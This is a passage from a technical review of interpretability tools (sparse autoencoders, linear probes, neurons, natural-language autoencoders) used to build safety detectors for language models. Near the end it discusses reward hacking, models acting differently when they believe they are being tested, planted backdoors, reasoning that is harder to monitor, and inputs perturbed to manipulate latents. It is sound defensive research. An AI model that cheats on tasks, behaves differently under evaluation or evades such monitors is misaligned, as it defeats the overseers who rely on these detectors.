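Kantamneni and colleagues tested a "living room" latent that covers only part of its concept. It had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it wasn't active on the French one at all.

The latent apparently tracked an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. English test data could not have revealed this, because the phrase and the idea occur together there. A developer can check for this problem without training or new labels by translating or rewording a few dozen positive examples and recording how often each important latent stays active.

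An SAE can also divide a concept among several latents, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a task that has unambiguous answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the activation at the word itself. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital.

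Splits were detected by adding latents to a probe one at a time. An extra latent counted as another part of the same concept if it raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised F1 sharply for the letter L but hardly changed it for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as a serious problem for interpreting a model, because people can easily recognise the parts. Splitting is riskier for a detector trained on little data. If all the labelled examples of L were lowercase, the probe would not learn to use the latent for capitals.

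### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome fault they call feature absorption. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe classified it correctly. A different latent, for forms of "short", was active instead.

The latent for "short" also carried information about the first letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of the linear probe for S. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The main S latent's similarity was about five times higher, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activation. When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for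 the correct letter fell sharply. Setting it to zero had little effect if they first removed the S direction from it.

Absorption happens because it makes the latents sparser without making the reconstruction less accurate. The word "short" always starts with S, so the features "short" and "starts with S" are both present whenever it appears. Suppose each feature adds 1 to the activation along its own direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents with a total size of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation by itself with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This solution has fewer active latents and a smaller sparsity penalty, but it only works if the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on "short". Training therefore favors a "starts with S"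 latent that makes this exception.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

The same could happen in a safety detector. Suppose an SAE has one latent for dangerous pathogens and another for anthrax. The general latent may be active on plague, smallpox and Ebola but not on anthrax, because the anthrax latent has absorbed that part of its meaning. Someone who reads the general latent's strongest examples would see a list of pathogens with no sign that the latent misses anthrax. A probe that uses the general latent would also miss anthrax unless its labelled data contained enough anthrax examples for it to select the anthrax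 latent too.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no SAE's latents matched the linear probes on the first-letter task. To measure it, they collected the words that a linear probe classified correctly but the relevant latents missed. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and also pointed slightly in the probe's direction. Then

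absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of words the linear probe correctly identifies

The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. Choosing a less sparse SAE reduces absorption, but latents in less sparse SAEs raised more false alarms, although they also caught more words. Latents in very sparse SAEs missed many words but were seldom wrong when active.

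A developer can look for absorption in a similar way, without measuring effects on the model, by examining the cases that a linear probe catches and the SAE probe misses. If a narrow latent is strongly active on these cases and its decoder direction has a positive similarity with the linear probe's direction, absorption is a likely cause of the misses.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that even without a strict hierarchy, simple correlations between features are enough to give an SAE incorrect latents when its L0 is wrong, even if all the features are linear. Hierarchy and correlation could both have contributed to the imperfect latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, where 10,880 of the 16,384 features belong to hierarchies and many features are correlated. The SAE design with the most accurate latents on that benchmark also had poor reconstructions, which is another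 reason not to choose an SAE by its reconstruction error.

### Extra latents on unfamiliar text

Latents can also be active when they shouldn't be. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos. The number of different latents active in a story rose steadily with the number of typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active in layer 6 than on clean text. Typos in exam questions also activated many extra latents in Llama 3.1 8B.

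This could affect a max-pooled probe in particular, because one stray latent on one token is enough to change its input. The extra latents can also serve as a warning. Suresh and colleagues combine them with the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

energy = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_k z(k) × log[(1 − p(k)) / p(k)]

Here s is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, and p(k) is how often latent k was active there. A latent that was active half the time adds nothing to the score, since log(1) is 0. A latent active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of its value, and one active 0.1% of the time adds 6.9. The score is therefore high when an input activates rare latents or the SAE reconstructs it poorly.

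The score was higher for text with typos than for normal text, and it also flagged successful jailbreaks as unusual. A developer could use the score to send inputs to another detector when the SAE is likely to be unreliable. The score works less well with TopK SAEs, because they fix the number of active latents in advance.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal note in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that an attacker can also manipulate latents by making small changes to an input.

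### Latents that differ between training runs

If latents were the model's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

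SAEs trained on the same data share only some of their latents. The overlap was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one were missing from all eight others. SAEs trained with a penalty on the total size of the latents shared more latents than TopK SAEs did. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it.

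Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The other SAE had no similar latent, so a developer who needed this one would not have found it there.

The instability looks less damaging in a larger study. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, much higher than in Llama, as might be expected from a smaller model and a narrower SAE. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

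Removing a set of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. The unstable latents also tended to track surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to have found the same information and divided it up differently. This matters only to some detectors, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains with a simple rotation. Suppose one latent alone determines the label, with a value of 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and a second latent is randomly 1 or −1. (Real latents are rarely negative, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.)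 Another SAE might instead learn their sum and difference, each divided by √2:

z′(1) = (z(1) + z(2)) / √2

z′(2) = (z(1) − z(2)) / √2

With suitable decoders, both SAEs give identical reconstructions. A probe that uses both new latents can add them to recover the original signal, so its AUC is still 1.0. A probe that uses only one has a mixture of signal and noise as its input, and its AUC falls to 0.875. Instability is therefore a problem mainly for probes that use a few latents and for people who interpret latents one by one.

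A developer can measure how much an SAE's random starting weights matter by building the same detector on two or three SAEs that differ only in those weights. If the detectors score similarly but use different latents, they may be reliable, but an explanation based on one detector's latents partly reflects that SAE's starting weights.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the standard tests can tell a properly trained SAE from one with parts that never learned anything. They made three handicapped versions:

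- In one, the decoder directions were random and training could not change them.
- In another, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the last, the encoder directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

In the main comparison, the handicapped SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted their latents, and 0.69 against 0.72 on the accuracy of probes that used a single latent. They also worked about as well for editing facts, such as which country a city is in.

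The headline figures take the best handicapped version for each test, so no single version matched the trained SAE throughout. The details for probes are more informative. The table shows accuracy on tasks such as identifying a text's language, topic or sentiment, using SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | One latent | Five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 |
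| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

With five latents, the trained SAE performed clearly better. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 single-latent comparisons, even though each comparison had only three training runs per version. This is good evidence that training improves the latents.

The two versions with a restricted decoder are also only partly random, because the encoder, whose output a probe uses, could learn freely in both. The limit of 0.8 still leaves the decoder room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a strong alignment, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.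 The SAE with a random encoder is the most relevant comparison for a detector, and it was clearly worse.

The experiment shows that a good score from one latent is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concept. A random SAE with more than 70,000 latents has some that match almost any label moderately well by chance, and a search with labelled data will find them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a judgement on SAEs. A developer can use their method as a control by training the detector on latents from a random encoder with the same width and sparsity. If the detector does no better with latents from the real SAE, the SAE's training hasn't improved detection.

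### Four explanations for the harmful-intent result

The causes that Smith and colleagues suspected behind their sparse probes' poor transfer have different implications. Better training could help if the SAE learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them, but even a perfect SAE would disappoint if harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts. If spurious patterns are to blame, removing their latents might be enough. The four explanations also predict different results in further tests:

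| Explanation | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of basic concepts | Sparse probes need many latents whichever SAE they use, even a very good one |
| The SAE learned the concepts badly | A probe on all the latents matches the raw probe, but a sparse one doesn't |
| The SAE is missing some concepts | A probe on the rebuilt activation stays behind even after training on varied data, and the reconstruction error contains the missing signal |
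| Spurious patterns are represented just as well | Removing irrelevant patterns from the data or the probe closes most of the gap |

There is strong evidence that SAEs learn some concepts badly. Linear probes beat single latents at detecting a word's first letter, which is about as simple as a concept can be, and at detecting the artificial features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which are simple by design. These results don't show that harmful intent is equally simple.

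A missing concept is hard to distinguish from a badly learned one, because the fault could lie in either the SAE's encoder or its decoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes a test that keeps the decoder but replaces the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each activation. If this search gives a better detector, the decoder had useful directions and the encoder was using them badly. If it doesn't, the directions are probably missing or wrong.

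Spurious patterns are probably not the main cause of the gap, because it remained after Smith and colleagues cleaned their data, and removing irrelevant latents only slightly improved Kantamneni and colleagues' probes. In both tests, the researchers could remove only the patterns they recognised as irrelevant, so subtler ones may have remained.

The idea that harmful intent is too complex for a few latents is the hardest to test, because nobody has a perfect SAE for a real model. Researchers could partly test it with artificial activations, by defining one label that depends on three known features and another that depends on 300, then giving sparse probes the true feature values. If the probes did well on the first label and badly on the second, the gap would show how much complexity alone can reduce accuracy. In a real model, researchers could train several SAEs with different starting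 weights and designs. If probes on every SAE needed hundreds of latents to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, the concept's complexity would be a more likely cause than a fault in any one SAE.

The probes on rebuilt activations provide the most direct evidence so far. They had access to everything the SAE had kept and still lost about 0.04 in AUC on unfamiliar prompts, so choosing better latents from the same SAE would probably not have closed the whole gap.

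## Repairs to SAEs and alternatives to them

Developers have to judge each repair to an SAE by its effect on detection, because a repair can improve reconstructions or make latents easier to read without producing a better detector. Detection can also improve while the latents become harder to read. When Smith and colleagues reset some latents before fine-tuning SAEs on chat data, the latents' descriptions seemed to get worse, but probes on these SAEs still beat probes on the original ones. The reset latents had little time to train, and the latents they replaced may have been easy to describe but useless for detecting harmful intent.

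### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are a remedy for feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues published the design in 2025. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the early ones to rebuild the activation without help from the later ones. If d(k) is the decoder direction of latent k, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

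ĥ(m) = b_dec + Σ_{k ≤ m} z(k) × d(k)

and the training loss adds up the errors for several values of m:

loss = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ(m)‖² + sparsity penalty

If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for example, the first 1,000 latents affect all three reconstruction errors, while the last 12,000 affect only the third. The early latents tend to learn broad concepts, because 1,000 narrow ones would reconstruct most activations poorly.

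In the earlier example, the features "starts with S" and "short" each add 1 to the activation in perpendicular directions. Suppose the S latent is among the first 1,000 and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the first 1,000 latents reconstruct neither feature, and their squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If it is active, the error is 1. An ordinary SAE's loss doesn't include this error, so leaving the S latent inactive on "short" lowers the sparsity penalty by about 0.59 × λ without increasing the reconstruction error. In the Matryoshka SAE, it also adds 1 to the loss, which outweighs the lower sparsity penalty unless λ is large.

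This protection works only if the general latent is in a smaller group than the specific one. In an SAE trained on ordinary web text, common concepts would probably fill the small groups, and the latents for "dangerous pathogens" and "anthrax" would both end up in the largest group. The anthrax latent could then still absorb part of the more general one. A safety detector may therefore benefit less than tests on spelling or other common features suggest.

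Smith and colleagues called the design an optimistic sign because a fairly small change to the loss seemed to have greatly reduced absorption. Bussmann and colleagues reported that, on Gemma-2-2B, probes on a few latents performed better with this design than with other SAEs, though reconstruction was slightly worse. This is some evidence that the design improves detection, but only relative to other SAEs.

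The design helps less with rare features. In their artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE recovered a few more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common ones, so it recovered about as few in total as two other designs. When all the features were equally common, it recovered almost none, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. These features occurred independently, without the hierarchies that cause absorption, so the results show a limit of the design but not a failure at its main purpose.

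Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. In Rahman's jailbreak benchmark, the SAE probe trailed the raw probe by almost as much on Gemma-3-4B as on the older Gemma-2-2B. If Rahman used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, Matryoshka training hardly narrowed the gap.

### Penalties on latents that are active too often

Some latents are active on a large share of all tokens and have no clear meaning. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't discourage them, because it limits only the average number of active latents per token. One latent active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to that average, the same as fifty latents that are each active on 1%.

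A frequency penalty makes the first arrangement more expensive. One possible form is

penalty = λ × Σ_k p(k) × (1 + p(k)/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra cost becomes large. With p₀ = 0.1, the single common latent costs 3.0 × λ and the fifty rare ones together cost 0.55 × λ. Training then has a reason to replace the common latent with several more selective ones.

The main argument for penalizing frequent latents is that it would make explanations easier to read, because these latents appear in the explanation of almost every alarm. It might also help a max-pooled probe detect its target, since the presence of a frequent latent in a long text is not evidence either way. But how strongly the latent activates could still be informative, and if it isn't, the probe can give it a weight of zero. Developers would therefore have to test whether the penalty improves detection.

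### Training on the text the detector will read

The best-supported way to improve detection is to train the SAE on data from the domain where it will be used. This improved detection on most of Bricken and colleagues' synthetic bioweapons tests, and training on chat data closed about half of the gap that Smith and colleagues found on harmful intent.

This is probably because a feature affects the training loss in proportion to its frequency. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 but appears on only one token in 100,000. Leaving it out adds 10² / 100,000 = 0.001 to the average squared error. If the developer adds enough relevant text to make the feature a hundred times more common, leaving it out adds 0.1, as much as leaving out a feature of strength 1 that appears on a tenth of all tokens.

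Results on other uses of SAEs are weaker evidence about detection. In Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3*, an SAE trained on a million chatbot conversations gave the most effective latents for chat applications, but the aim was to change the model's behaviour. A latent that steers well may not be active on every case a detector should flag.

Domain training also requires knowing the domain in advance. A developer can collect biology text for a bioweapons detector, or Japanese text for Rakuten, but can't collect text for a kind of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

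### Using the model's own neurons

A more radical response is to do without the SAE and build detectors on neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and writes the result back along a fixed direction:

a = SiLU(w_gate·h) × (w_up·h)

output = a × w_out

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The value a can be positive or negative, and researchers often treat the two signs as separate detectors. A probe on neurons has the same form as an SAE probe but uses these values instead of the latents. The model already computes them, so the developer doesn't need to train or run an encoder, and no information is lost to reconstruction error.

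Researchers largely gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues that most of these things are related, because a neuron adds neighbouring meanings to its original one during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata also retrained an old image model with a better architecture, keeping the training data and model size the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

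Studies of language models provide similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces an output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its feed-forward units on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those units to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

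A safety detector has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject, which is harder than separating them from random text. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test also gives reason for caution, because the neurons that best detected a two-word phrase were almost never most active on text containing it.

The number of necessary neurons is also disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests on 23 open models that allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues also left untouched a feed-forward unit that runs on every token in the model they used. If that unit is counted, about 18% of the active neurons remained.

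Nobody could read 286,000 neurons to understand one token. This is a serious problem for explaining the whole model, but much less of one for a detector, which may need only a few neurons that track its target.

A neuron's output can have a single meaning even when its input does not. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. A hacking detector that relied on this neuron would also flag text about the Gospel. The finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once therefore doesn't imply that each neuron makes a good detector.

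*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports the most relevant test. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose neurons for each target using the neurons' descriptions, the passages on which they were most active and their contributions to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore seem useful to a developer who has neither labels nor an SAE, though a trained probe remains the better choice when labels are available.

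### Features that need more than one direction

Other researchers doubt that single units are the right thing to look for. Some concepts may occupy a plane or a curved surface. For example, a model can arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath of Goodfire explained the company's shift from SAEs towards such geometric structure. Cammarata, who argues for neurons, also works at Goodfire.

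An SAE can represent a circular feature, such as the days of the week, only with separate directions, so it may learn one latent for each part of the circle. A probe trained on examples about Monday and Tuesday could then select the latents for those days and miss examples about Friday. A method that treated the whole circle as one feature would avoid this form of feature splitting.

Linear probes can also fail on such features. Suppose a concept is present in four forms, with activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and absent at (0, 0). A linear probe gives each point the score w·h + b. The four positive points sum to zero, so their scores average b, which is also the score of the negative point. No choice of w can therefore put all four positives above the negative. The squared length of the activation separates them, because it is 1 for every positive and 0 for the negative.

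An SAE with one latent for each of the four directions would also solve this, since its latents sum to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Curved structure could therefore give an SAE probe an advantage over a linear one. But a small neural network on the raw activations could learn the same rule, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression beat such networks more often than not, so the targets in their benchmark apparently don't often have this shape. On the harmful intent test, a linear probe scored nearly perfectly, so a curved one could hardly improve on it.

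A July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes features with many dimensions from representations that are not linear at all. Most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but researchers would have to start again if activations did not combine by addition and scaling. For a detector, the practical response in either case is to include a small non-linear probe among the baselines and test whether it helps on unfamiliar data.

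### Translating activations into text

A linear probe outputs one number and an SAE outputs values for a fixed set of latents, but other tools describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. This training data is limited because researchers can supply answers only for what they already know about an activation.

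Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by using text in place of latents. Their system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor processes only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

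The loss is the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the text up to each token. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's style from drifting. The summaries alone explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished systems explained 60–80%.

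Descriptions can express combinations that no single latent covers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. The team also built a simple detector that searched the descriptions for names of languages. In five conversations with different language switches, the descriptions mentioned the target language well before the model wrote in it.

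These systems also produce false details. A description of a text about a dynasty may mention a king who isn't in the text, though the general theme is usually right. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so a detector could require several descriptions to agree before it flags anything. As with an SAE, the reconstruction error may contain the signal that a detector needs.

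Generating descriptions also takes a lot of compute. If each description is 150 tokens long, describing the activations at every token of a 500-token message means generating 75,000 tokens with a model as large as the original. An operator would have to describe only a small sample of tokens, or only the messages that a linear probe had already flagged.

Anthropic nevertheless uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

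### Whether detection needs better foundations

There is a strong case that detecting known behaviours doesn't require better foundations when plenty of examples are available. Linear probes are accurate, take little compute and don't need a list of the model's concepts. The deployed systems at Anthropic and Google described earlier use raw activations. Goodfire has argued for both geometric structure and neurons, but it also chose probes when it had a definite target. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes on activations to detect reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating on a task, while it is happening.

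Google DeepMind's interpretability team now works directly on safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Under this approach, a better SAE is worth building only if a practical task requires one.

The opposing argument concerns behaviours for which nobody has examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an original aim of interpretability was to find harmful behaviours that a model's developers had not foreseen. A developer can't train a probe for such a behaviour before someone has noticed it. Training a probe for hidden behaviour is even harder, because a model that acts normally whenever its input looks like a test will produce few positive examples.

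Lindsey adds that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes inspecting activations more urgent, but linear probes also inspect activations, so it is a reason to work on better foundations only where people don't know what to train a probe on.

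Much of the disagreement disappears if developers separate discovery from routine detection, as Peng and colleagues do. Once an investigator finds an unforeseen behaviour, people can write or collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a handful of positive examples may be enough. An SAE, a set of neurons or a written description would then help to find the behaviour but would not be part of the finished detector.

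This handover isn't possible for some targets, such as a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, which nobody can label with confidence because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions indirectly. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track the belief to some extent, but it doesn't give an error rate for any single conversation. A developer could train a linear probe to separate tests from real use, but the probe might learn the style of the tests instead of the model's belief.

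Most of the evidence that newer tools can find hidden behaviour comes from models in which researchers had planted that behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the alternatives, and could succeed without the data that had caused the misalignment. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors (responses a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger).

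Both results show progress on a problem that a plain linear probe can't address without labels. But the tasks were easier than real monitoring in one important way, because the auditor was investigating a model that did have a hidden behaviour. A monitor on live traffic has to detect behaviour that may occur once in millions of conversations, without raising too many false alarms on the rest.
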